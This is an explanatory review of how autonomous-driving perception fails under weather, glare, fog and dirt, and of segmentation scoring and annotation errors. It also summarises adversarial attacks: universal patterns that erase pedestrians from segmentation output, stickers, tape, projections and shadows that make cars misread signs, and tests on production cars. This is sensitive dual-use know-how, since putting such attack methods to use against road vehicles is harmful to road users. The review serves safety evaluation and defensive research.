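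The table gives the change in the collision rate in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant.

| Condition | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate on clean frames | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Dirt over the road user | +4.8* | +0.6 |
| Same dirt elsewhere | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Strongest glare over the road user | +4.8* | +0.7 |
| Medium glare elsewhere | −0.4 | +2.8* |
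| Fog | +4.1* | +8.7* |

For AutoVLA, the effect of degradation depends almost entirely on where it falls in the image. Among the scenes where it collided only when dirt covered the road user, 92.3% of the plans went further than the plan from the clean image, by 5.4 metres on average. It planned as if the hidden stretch of road were empty. Qwen-Drive slowed down when dirt or strong glare hid the road user, which is the sensible response, but it did not slow down in fog. Glare elsewhere in the frame raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate, so the paper's general conclusion that degradation is harmless when it does not cover the road user holds better for AutoVLA than for Qwen-Drive.

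The duration of the glare also matters. The strongest glare raised AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9% when it covered all four frames the model receives, but only to 16.6% when it covered just the latest frame. The fog result is less certain, because fog did not significantly raise either model's rate on a second set of 599 scenes. AutoVLA's plans collide in 16% of clean scenes, while the human drivers' paths never do, so only the differences between clean and degraded scenes are informative. All the scenes are recordings, so a bad plan never changed the camera images that followed.

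In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran such tests on a moving car. A small network that uses only camera images steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 kilometres per hour along an urban street with parked cars and no lane markings. Software altered the live images at up to five strengths. Simulated sun glare made the car run wide in a bend at the three highest strengths. Compression made it oversteer at the same three strengths, although the network's average steering error on recorded compressed images had been modest. Random noise and motion blur did not stop the car even at full strength.

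Across all the camera disturbances, error on recordings correlated only moderately with failure on the road (0.56), and none of the five disturbances with the most error on recordings were among the five worst on the road. The mismatch was greater with a separate lidar system. Under one kind of simulated noise, that system kept over 96% of its detections on average, but the car still failed at every noise strength.

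The researchers also tested the network in real adverse conditions, driving the full 450-metre route three times in each. In sunlight glare, all three runs ended in what they classed as a collision. No run reached the end with raindrops or with mud on the windscreen, and only one of three did on a wet road. On a shorter route, simulated raindrops at full strength had caused no failure, which is a reason to distrust good results in simulated rain. After further training on artificially altered pictures, the same network completed every run in every condition. That is a large improvement for little effort, but it comes from three runs per condition, on the street where the network had trained.

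### A stop sign in 2,028 simulated scenes

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a single task in a much wider range of conditions. In their simulation, published in February 2026, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They ran five detectors on the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. All were trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

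The first 972 scenes combined three settings each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and signs with altered contrast, texture and colour. At each distance the researchers averaged the confidence values from the five detectors, counting any below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay at or above that level. This test is strict because if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94. The researchers used the spread between the five values to measure disagreement.

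Many scenes passed, but the table shows some that failed. Fog and the height of the sun were the weather settings with the largest effects.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | near 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | near 0 | 11–12 m |
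| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, "severe sun glare" | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, heavy fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone delayed recognition to 13.5 metres, and the worst weather shortened that distance by only about two metres more. The paper nevertheless presents the second and third scenes as failures of rain, fog and darkness combined with the ambulance. The glare scene puts the sun at −10 degrees, below the horizon, a setting the paper elsewhere calls night. Its result at the stopping distance is the same as in clear daylight, so the altered sign is enough to explain both. Fog did make a difference, lowering the result for the altered sign from 0.40 to almost nothing, although the sun was lower in that scene too.

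Confidence also did not rise steadily as the car approached. With the altered sign in clear daylight, it fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, recovered to 0.70, and dropped again to 0.42 at 16.5 metres. A planner that had begun to brake might stop braking at such a dip. The researchers saw a similar dip with a real car at 10 miles per hour and a person standing partly in front of the sign, when confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance. They agreed nearly perfectly, so a low spread between detectors is no evidence that their answer is correct.

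The study covers one class of object and two real drives. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's pictures are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur. The fixed stopping distance also makes the detectors' results in rain look better than they should. Stopping on a wet road takes about twice the distance, so a detector that passed in the rain at 26 metres may still have detected the object far too late. The detectors are general-purpose models, and the results do not give a failure rate for any car on sale.

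### Zoox and the smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas. No cones blocked the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the official record of the US road safety agency, Zoox reported that the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters put out cones. Nobody was hurt.

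Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software, saying it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording covers both a failure to perceive the smoke and a failure to act after perceiving it. Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank, so we can't tell from the record whether the software labelled the smoke as something harmless, gave it no label, or registered it and drove on. The hard braking suggests that the software eventually registered something, which could have been the smoke or an object inside it.

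Zoox first strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. On July 15 it released new software that "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company found no other such event in its records. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, a wider problem than smoke.

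### How often against how badly

The corruption tests apply a condition to every scene, so they measure how much damage it does when present, but not how often it occurs. A mild, common condition can produce more colliding plans overall than a severe, rare one. In Guo and Song's recordings, Qwen-Drive's plans collided in 5.1% of real night scenes and 3.5% of day scenes, a difference of 1.6 points, while simulated fog added 8.7 points. Suppose that a quarter of a car's encounters with road users happen at night and one in a hundred in fog. Night would then add 40 colliding plans per 10,000 encounters, and fog about 9. The shares of encounters are invented, and the night scenes differ from the day scenes in more than light.

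On that reasoning, darkness, low sun and dirty lenses probably deserve more attention than dense fog in most places, and isolated dead pixels deserve little. The ranking would change for a fleet in a foggy valley, or for one without lens cleaning. Corrupted weights are hard to rank, because the effect of one flipped bit ranges from none to disabling the network, and how often bits flip depends on the memory. Severe conditions still need attention, because US regulators have investigated crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and airborne dust.

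Conditions also occur together, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Moving the simulated dirt from the far side of the frame to the road user raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 1.7 points in daytime recordings and by 9.0 points at night.

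## Labelling every pixel, and why the usual scores hide dangerous errors

In Guo and Song's recordings, the same simulated dirt did far more harm when it covered a road user than when it was on the other side of the frame. The usual scores for semantic segmentation count wrong pixels regardless of their position, and a wrong pixel of sky counts as much as a wrong pixel of pedestrian.

### One label for every pixel

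A segmentation network picks the highest-scoring class separately at every pixel. Most designs shrink the picture and then enlarge the result. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, FCN-8s. Its encoder reduces the picture to a coarse grid that represents roughly what is where, and its decoder interpolates this grid back to full size. One cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so that grid alone would blur outlines and lose small objects. The decoder therefore mixes in finer grids from earlier in the network.

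Each pixel's label depends on a large area of the picture, and the areas for neighbouring pixels mostly overlap. Neighbouring labels therefore tend to be right or wrong together, so errors are more likely to form patches than isolated dots.

### How a pedestrian vanishes from the score

The simplest score is pixel accuracy:

pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels / all pixels

Intersection over union (IoU) scores one class at a time:

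IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "person", TP is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator label as person. FP is the number that only the network labels as person, and FN is the number that only the annotator does. Researchers usually report mean IoU, which is the average IoU over all classes.

Take an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the size used in Cityscapes, a public collection of annotated street scenes. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,260 pixels, so an object's size in the picture is 2,260 times its real size divided by its distance. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 60 metres away, then measures

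2,260 × 1.7 / 60 ≈ 64 pixels by 2,260 × 0.5 / 60 ≈ 19 pixels

If we treat her as a rectangle, she fills about 1,200 of the 2.1 million pixels, or 0.06%. A network that labels her "road" and gets everything else right has a pixel accuracy of 99.94%. She is also within the critical distance, which Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues put at up to 60 metres in *What Does Really Count?*, assuming a speed of 50 kilometres per hour and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

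IoU is stricter. If she were the only person in the test, missing her would make the IoU for "person" 0. But tests commonly add up the pixels of all images before dividing, so people close to the camera count for more. A second pedestrian of the same size 10 metres away fills 36 times as many pixels, about 43,400. A network that finds the second pedestrian but misses the first has an IoU for "person" of 43,400/44,600, or 0.97. The miss lowers the average IoU over the 19 classes that Cityscapes tests normally use by about 0.14 points out of 100.

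In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues measured how IoU changes with distance in a driving simulator, using 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away. The average IoU per pedestrian fell roughly in a straight line with distance, which a single overall score cannot show. Geometry explains part of such a fall. With the camera in the example, an outline one pixel too small all round gives an IoU of 0.98 at 10 metres but only 0.87 at 60 metres, so a lower IoU for a distant pedestrian doesn't necessarily mean that the network missed them.

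### The same number of wrong pixels, along an edge or in a cluster

Suppose a network draws the outlines of several parked cars one pixel too wide, mislabelling 1,200 pixels in total. At 20 metres one pixel spans about 9 millimetres, so each car appears a centimetre or two wider than it is, and a planner leaves far more room than that. If the 1,200 wrong pixels instead form one cluster on the road ahead, the network may have missed an entire pedestrian.

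Edge errors matter more where an obstacle meets the road in front of the car, because the camera views the road at a shallow angle. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, one row of pixels at 60 metres covers about a metre of road. The planner's safety buffer has to allow for that as well.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) turned this reasoning into a yes-or-no test in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. The test first discards errors outside a critical region, which they set at the bottom centre of the image. It then discards errors on the edge of an object if the wrong label is the class on the other side of that edge. Finally, it slides a square window over the image and marks the image unsafe if the remaining errors fill at least half of any window. The smallest window was 20 pixels wide. Larger windows need checking too, because a large window can contain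 a higher share of errors than any smaller one inside it.

The test classified one of the two Cityscapes images presented as unsafe, at a pixel accuracy of 0.86, and the other as safe, at 0.84. Accuracy and safety can therefore rank images differently, but two images are too few to show how often this happens.

The test also has gaps. If the network misses the whole pedestrian at 60 metres, her 19-pixel width nearly fills the window, and the test detects the error. If a parked van hides half her width, only about 9 columns (47% of the window) are wrong, so the image passes. Yet a person stepping out from behind a van is a well-known hazard. Cheng and colleagues mention that narrower windows could help with thin objects. They also treat all confusions equally, so labelling a car as a truck counts as much as labelling a pedestrian as road.

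Breitenstein and colleagues kept IoU but gave each wrong pixel a weight:

weighted IoU = TP / (TP + the sum of the weights of all wrong pixels)

The weight rises in crowds, at short distances, where the network's confidence is low and where the predicted class is in an unusual place. It also depends on which classes the network confused, with the highest penalty for mistaking a person for road. The researchers relabelled part of a person as road in one image. The ordinary mean IoU was then 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, while the weighted version was 56.03%. The paper gives no weighted score for the same image before the change, so the relabelling may not account for the whole difference.

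Even with weighting, large objects can still dominate the score. The paper's settings cap each pixel's weight at 4. If every pixel of the missed pedestrian at 60 metres had that weight, the "person" score in the two-pedestrian example would still be 43,400/48,200, or 0.90. Averaging also reduces the effect of the weights. Over the Cityscapes validation set (the images kept back for testing), ordinary and weighted mean IoU were almost the same, at 80.23% and 80.35%.

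### Counting people instead of pixels

A more direct approach is to count missed people, which Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) do by zone in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*. For a car travelling at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the zones reach 12.5 metres ahead (the emergency braking distance), 25 metres (the normal braking distance) and 50 metres (twice the normal braking distance). The pedestrian at 60 metres is outside all three zones but within the limit used by Breitenstein and colleagues. Whether missing her counts as a dangerous error therefore depends on the speed, braking and reaction time that the tester assumes.

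Counting people also requires a rule for when the network has found someone. Segmentation does not separate people who stand close together, so even a perfect patch over two pedestrians of similar size has an IoU of only about 0.5 with each. Brüggemann and colleagues correct for this by leaving out pixels that rightly belong to the other person, which raises the IoU from 0.50 to 0.99 in their example. They count a pedestrian as found if the corrected IoU exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold can be misleading because a few correct pixels on a pedestrian's coat may be enough to pass it. Later software often filters the segmentation output and may remove those pixels.

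A network could do well on a score based only on missed people by reporting people everywhere. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) address this in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* with two weighted scores, one for dangerous objects that the detector misses and one for false objects that would disrupt driving. They applied these scores to nine object detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the detector that ranked first on the standard score was not the best choice on theirs.

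### The price of finding more people

Safety-weighted evaluation scores leave the network's output unchanged, so they add no false objects, but changing the rule that turns the network's class scores into labels does add them. Street scenes contain far more road than people, so a network trained on them favours the more common class when the picture is unclear. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that road pixels outnumber person pixels by about 25 to 1 in Cityscapes.

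One remedy is to divide each class's probability by how often that class occurs at that position in the training images. Suppose the network gives "road" 0.90 and "person" 0.06 at a pixel that was road in half the training images and a person in 1% of them. The ordinary rule chooses road. The corrected values are 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for road and 0.06/0.01 = 6 for person, so the corrected rule chooses person. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes this as a choice of penalties for errors, with larger penalties for overlooking rarer classes.

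Chan and colleagues tested the rule on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They counted patches of people, including riders, and treated a patch as found if at least one of its pixels was labelled correctly. Because the corrected rule reported so many false people, they also trained a filter that used the network's uncertainty, the patch's position and the labels around it to remove doubtful patches. A bicycle next to a person was the most useful clue that the person was real.

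| Network and rule | People missed | False people | False people added per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, ordinary rule | 839 | 865 | – |
| Smaller, corrected rule | 476 | 4,885 | 11.1 |
| Smaller, corrected rule and filter | 553 | 1,606 | 2.6 |
| Smaller, partly corrected rule and filter | 611 | 1,247 | 1.7 |
| Larger network, ordinary rule | 679 | 774 | – |
| Larger, corrected rule | 421 | 3,003 | 8.6 |
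| Larger, corrected rule and filter | 508 | 1,272 | 2.9 |

For the smaller network, the corrected rule avoided 43% of the misses but produced almost ten false people per image, up from fewer than two. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable. The filter left far fewer false people for each miss avoided, but it also removed some of the real people the rule had found. Replacing the smaller network with the larger one reduced both kinds of error, which no change of rule did. These networks date from 2019, and newer ones should make fewer errors, though the trade-off remains.

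*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adds that many of the false labels are isolated pixels in places where the class almost never occurs. Dividing by a tiny frequency there makes even a very small probability large enough for the class to be chosen. These isolated pixels are easier to filter out than a false patch the size and shape of a person.

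### Patterns that erase pedestrians

An attacker has to change only one label to fool an image classifier, but thousands at once to fool a segmentation network. Neighbouring labels depend on much the same input, so the attacker can't choose a separate perturbation for each. In 2017 it was therefore unclear whether one fixed pattern could change that many labels across many images.

Metzen and colleagues made a faint pattern that changed no colour value by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255, which people notice only on close inspection. When they added it to Cityscapes images not used to make it, 92% of the pixels that FCN-8s had labelled as pedestrian got a different label. They wanted pixels that weren't labelled as pedestrian to keep their labels, and 86% did. The same pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another collection of street scenes. With a limit of 2 brightness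 steps, the share hidden in Cityscapes fell to 34%.

They also made a pattern that forced the network to output one particular street scene whatever the camera recorded. On a different network, PSPNet, the pattern reduced IoU from 75.8% to 8.8% but did not produce the chosen scene, so control over the result depended on having the right network. The attack also required exact control over the digital image, and they state that it does not work directly in the physical world.

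*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that fixed patterns are of special interest because a camera taking 20 frames a second leaves little time to compute a new perturbation for each frame. The paper also showed that perturbations made for single images can erase a pedestrian or car from the output and fill the space with the surrounding class. The output then looks like an ordinary empty street, so a check for implausible scenes might miss the error.

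Mean IoU is a poor measure of such attacks. If a pattern erased every person from the predicted labels and left the other 18 classes almost untouched, mean IoU would fall by little more than five points.

Segmentation networks proved as vulnerable as classifiers once they were tested with stronger attacks. Researchers had believed for some years that segmentation was more robust, and *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces this belief to weak tests. The early attacks tried to raise the average error over all pixels, and much of their effort went into pixels that were already wrong. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) found that existing tests had severely overestimated robustness, and that some networks trained to resist attack were not robust at all. Training worked better when it started from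 an image classifier that was already robust, and took as little as a sixth of the time.

The largest comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 76 segmentation models. Over the years, accuracy on clean images has risen much faster than robustness. Adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, a standard size in such tests, made almost all the models fail completely. Models that performed better under simulated weather and noise were not reliably better under attack.

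Robust training helps, and Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved it in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* by training on attacks that start at uncertain pixels and spread to confident ones. But Matyasko and colleagues have since developed an attack that did more damage on average than five earlier ones, against both ordinary and robustly trained networks. Published robustness figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

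All of these tests alter the whole image. An attacker at the roadside is more likely to use a printed patch, and for segmentation the evidence on patches is less alarming. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) pasted a patch covering about 2% of the picture into the centre of Cityscapes images. A patch made for SegFormer reduced that network's mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.45, and one made for BiSeNetV2 reduced that network's from 0.68 to 0.30. The other five networks lost between about 0.04 and 0.13 to their own patches. A patch made for one network barely affected any other, with changes below 0.003.

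An attacker who does not know which network a car uses would therefore gain little from such a patch. These patches were also digital, always in the same position and never at an angle. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that Nesti and colleagues, whose tests included real scenes, also found segmentation hard to corrupt with patches. Still, mean IoU could understate the danger of a patch that puts a false fence across the lane, since a fence of only a few pixels can make a car brake.

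### Errors in the annotations

Every score so far assumes that the human annotation is right, but annotators outline thousands of objects and make mistakes. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, found 459 annotation errors in the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, nearly one per image. The errors include missing objects and wrong classes, and the researchers say there may be more. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) shows Cityscapes images in which annotators left areas of road, sky, car and pavement unlabelled. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) found overlooked and swapped labels in Cityscapes and three general image datasets.

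Penquitt and colleagues also checked 200 random images from each of four other collections. They found 35 errors in COCO, 21 in ADE20K and 13 in PascalVOC, which contain everyday photographs, and 95 in LIVECell, which contains microscope images. These numbers are minimums, because people reviewed only the places the software flagged. They are also not a fair basis for ranking the collections, since the software worked better on some than on others.

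Annotation errors affect test scores in different ways. If the annotator labelled a distant pedestrian as road, a network that finds her is marked as making a false detection, and one that misses her is marked as correct. If the annotator left a car unlabelled, many scoring programs skip those pixels, so missing the car doesn't lower the score. Small disagreements about outlines also limit the highest possible score. If the annotation were one pixel too wide all round, even a perfect network would reach an IoU of only about 0.88 for the pedestrian at 60 metres.

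Annotation errors matter most when comparing models that perform similarly. Chan and colleagues' larger network missed 160 fewer patches of people than the smaller one. The 459 annotation errors involve all classes, so they probably don't overturn that result, but they could easily reverse a difference of ten or twenty. As a network misses fewer people, annotation mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

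### When a model makes the labels

Annotating every pixel by hand is slow and expensive, so developers can have a large network label recorded drives and then train a smaller one on the result. This produces far more data, but the smaller network also trains on the large one's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but the smaller network learns the systematic ones. For example, if the large network regularly labels people under umbrellas as background, the smaller one learns that an umbrella is a sign of background. Penquitt and colleagues cite work on automatically labelled data in which detectors trained on badly placed boxes performed worse, and other work suggesting that larger models are more likely to memorise wrong labels.

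The damage can go unnoticed if the test labels come from the same source. Suppose the labelling network misses 5% of pedestrians and the new network copies it exactly. The test then shows no missed pedestrians, although the new network misses 5% of them. If the new network instead finds half of the people the labelling network missed, its score gets worse because the test counts them as false detections.

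Software that searches for annotation errors is of limited help here. The method of Penquitt and colleagues compares the annotation with another network's prediction, and it worked about as well without the photograph as with it, so it depends on the annotation and the prediction being different. A network's prediction will often differ from a human annotation where the person made a mistake. But if a similar network made the annotation, both networks may have missed the same pedestrian, and the method won't flag the error for a human to check. Finding it requires a source that fails in different ways, such as a person looking at the original image or a lidar return from something solid in the road.

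## Misread traffic signs and lights

Lidar can detect a pedestrian whom the camera software missed, but it can't determine whether the number on a sign is 35 or 85, because the digits differ only in paint. The car also depends entirely on the label to follow a sign. It can still steer around a pedestrian mislabeled as a pole, because it detects a solid object either way, but nothing else on the road would reveal that it had misread a 35 as an 85.

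An autonomous vehicle can check its reading of a permanent sign against a stored map. The map doesn't help with a speed limit that road workers posted that morning, and it can store a traffic light's position but not its current colour.

### How a car reads a sign

After a detector finds a sign, a classifier, often part of the same network, identifies its type. The camera records the same sign in many frames, so the software can combine several readings before it accepts one. The software must then determine whether the sign applies to this car, since a speed limit may cover only lorries or only an exit lane.

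Many signs that change the speed limit carry no number. An end-of-motorway sign, for example, introduces a national default limit, so the software has to identify the country to apply the right one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, the speed-limit display and warning that every new car in the EU must have. It allows manufacturers to use cameras, map data or both to determine the limit.

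Other cars may not check their sign readings against a map. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. At least 13 brands offer sign recognition with a windscreen camera, and for 12 of those they found no mention of any other source of sign information.

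Once the car has a speed limit, it displays the limit, warns a driver who exceeds it, or acts on it. *Vehicle Assistance* (2025), a protocol from Euro NCAP, the body that gives European cars their safety stars, defines a speed limiter and a form of cruise control that take their set speed from the sign reader, "with or without driver confirmation". A misread sign is more dangerous with cruise control because it can speed the car up, while a limiter can only hold it back.

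### Stickers, tape, projections and shadows

The best-known study of altered signs is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017). They searched for a single pattern that would produce the wrong label at many distances and angles, so that it would keep working as a camera approached. They also confined the pattern to the surface of the sign and to printable colours. They wanted the classifier to label a stop sign as a particular speed limit, and the table shows how often that happened.

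| Alteration to the stop sign | Network | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern printed over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the moving tests, the researchers filmed with a phone from a car at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

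These rates describe two small classifiers that the researchers built themselves and whose weights they knew. The US one distinguished only 17 kinds of sign. The researchers also cropped every image by hand, so neither network had to find the sign first. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the intended speed limit 70% of the time on the US network and 60% on the German one, though both networks still mislabeled the sign at least 90% of the time. Some of the attacks also succeeded only narrowly. At one angle, "speed limit 45" had a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" had 0.31.

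A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues raised this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign, which removes the need to alter each object but requires access to the car.

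In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign and drove towards it in two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera (the EyeQ3 version). The car's display showed 85. The researchers began with four stickers designed to fool their own classifier, then removed stickers until a single small piece of tape on the number was enough. The car began to accelerate towards 85 when one type of cruise control was engaged in a particular way, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. In testing that McAfee describes as very limited, a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign.

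Mobileye replied, CBS News reported, that the altered sign could also mislead a human driver, and that the system was there to support a driver. The first point is fair, because the tape changed the shape of a digit, which is more like vandalism than like the faint patterns used in laboratories. But a human driver who misread the digit would probably still doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road. The older system either had no such check or did not act on it.

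A driver-warning system can mistake a projected image for a real traffic sign. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) describes a test in which a drone projected a sign and one such system, the Mobileye 630 PRO, which relies on a camera, notified the driver of it as if it were real. Lidar could have helped here because, although it can't read a sign, it can show that there is no metal plate where the camera software reports one.

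A shadow alone can make a network misread a traffic sign. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested two conventional networks on German signs with shadows chosen to cause errors. Accuracy fell from 95% to 56% on one network and from 96% to 23% on the other. Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 69% and 60%, but lowered accuracy on clean signs to 74% and 68%. None of six simpler remedies, such as compressing the image, improved either network's accuracy by more than about two points, and most reduced it.

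Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, did much better after further training on road signs. Without that training, none got more than 31% of ordinary signs right. After training, the best still got about 98% right under the same kind of attack, and another got about 83%. The tests used altered pictures from a dataset, so the results are limited evidence of how a real shadow behaves as a car drives up to it.

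### Published attacks on four production cars

Such results matter on the road only if they hold for cars whose software the attacker has never seen. Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of this, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which car is which, only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

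They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the successor to the stop-sign stickers. Each had already worked on networks other than the one it was made for, as an attack on a closed commercial system must. The researchers made each attack twice, once with each of two publicly available detectors that stood in for the cars' unknown software. This gave six altered versions each of a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of car and altered sign. The last column of the table covers a separate experiment, described below.

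| Function tested | Altered signs that worked | Car remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attacks worked in two of the 30 combinations, or 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. The reported rates also did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had fooled a commercial vehicle with it. The successor to the stop-sign stickers had a reported rate of only 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from Car 2 in every run. Car 2's stop-sign reader was therefore easier to fool than most laboratory networks. The researchers could not find out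 why, and they told the manufacturer about the problem.

The test has limits that could skew its results in different directions. None of the three original attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them, matching or beating the published success rates in two cases and coming within three percentage points in the third. They ran each combination only three times. They argue that more runs would hardly change the outcome because the three always agreed, but an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. They drove at 5 miles per hour in bright sun on the roof of a car park. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, based on results from four models.

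### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Part of the explanation may be what the researchers call spatial memorization, in which a car stores a sign together with its location and clears it only on passing that location. They parked each car, held up a sign beside the road ahead for one or three seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. By comparison, software that tracks moving objects typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing it.

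The way the cars handle signs suits the way drivers use them. A new speed limit begins at the sign, and the cars displayed it only when they were about halfway past. A stop sign matters until the car reaches it, even if a lorry temporarily blocks the view.

For someone trying to hide a sign, the memory is a serious obstacle, because a single lapse during the approach is enough for the car to store it. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it detects, and suppose an attack works in any one stretch with probability *x*. Then

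chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

When *x* = 0.5 and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to printed signs that they measured outdoors. The successor to the stop-sign stickers hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, even against the network it was designed for. Its average success rate was 57%, which falls to 6.6% if the car remembers signs it has already detected. The inventors of another of the three attacks had also designed a false stop sign, so the researchers compared hiding a real sign with planting a false one on six networks that neither was designed for. Hiding had a success rate of 12.4% and planting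 64.2%. The figure for planting is a calculation, since nobody tried false signs on the four cars.

The formula treats the stretches as independent, but they aren't quite. A sticker that fools a network at 20 metres has a better than average chance of fooling it at 15, so hiding a sign is probably somewhat easier than the formula predicts, and planting one somewhat harder. Hiding a sign is also easier when the car is moving faster. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 90% of one-second stretches over the last 30 metres. At 30 miles per hour the car covers that distance in 2.2 seconds and misses the sign 79% of the time. At 5 miles per hour it takes 13.4 seconds and misses the sign 24% of the time. By the researchers' own reasoning, their slow test on the car park roof was therefore hard for the attacks, and some that failed there might work on a road.

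Memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 1 had no memory, yet all six altered stop signs failed to fool it, and the only car that any attack fooled did have memory. The simplest reading is that most of the patterns didn't carry over to the software in the cars, and that memory made the attacks even harder.

The researchers count an attack as a failure if the car recognises the stop sign at any point before passing it. That is reasonable if the car only shows the sign as an icon on the dashboard. But a car that has to brake by itself from 30 miles per hour needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the brakes come on at once, so it can't stop in time if a sticker hides the sign until the last 10 metres.

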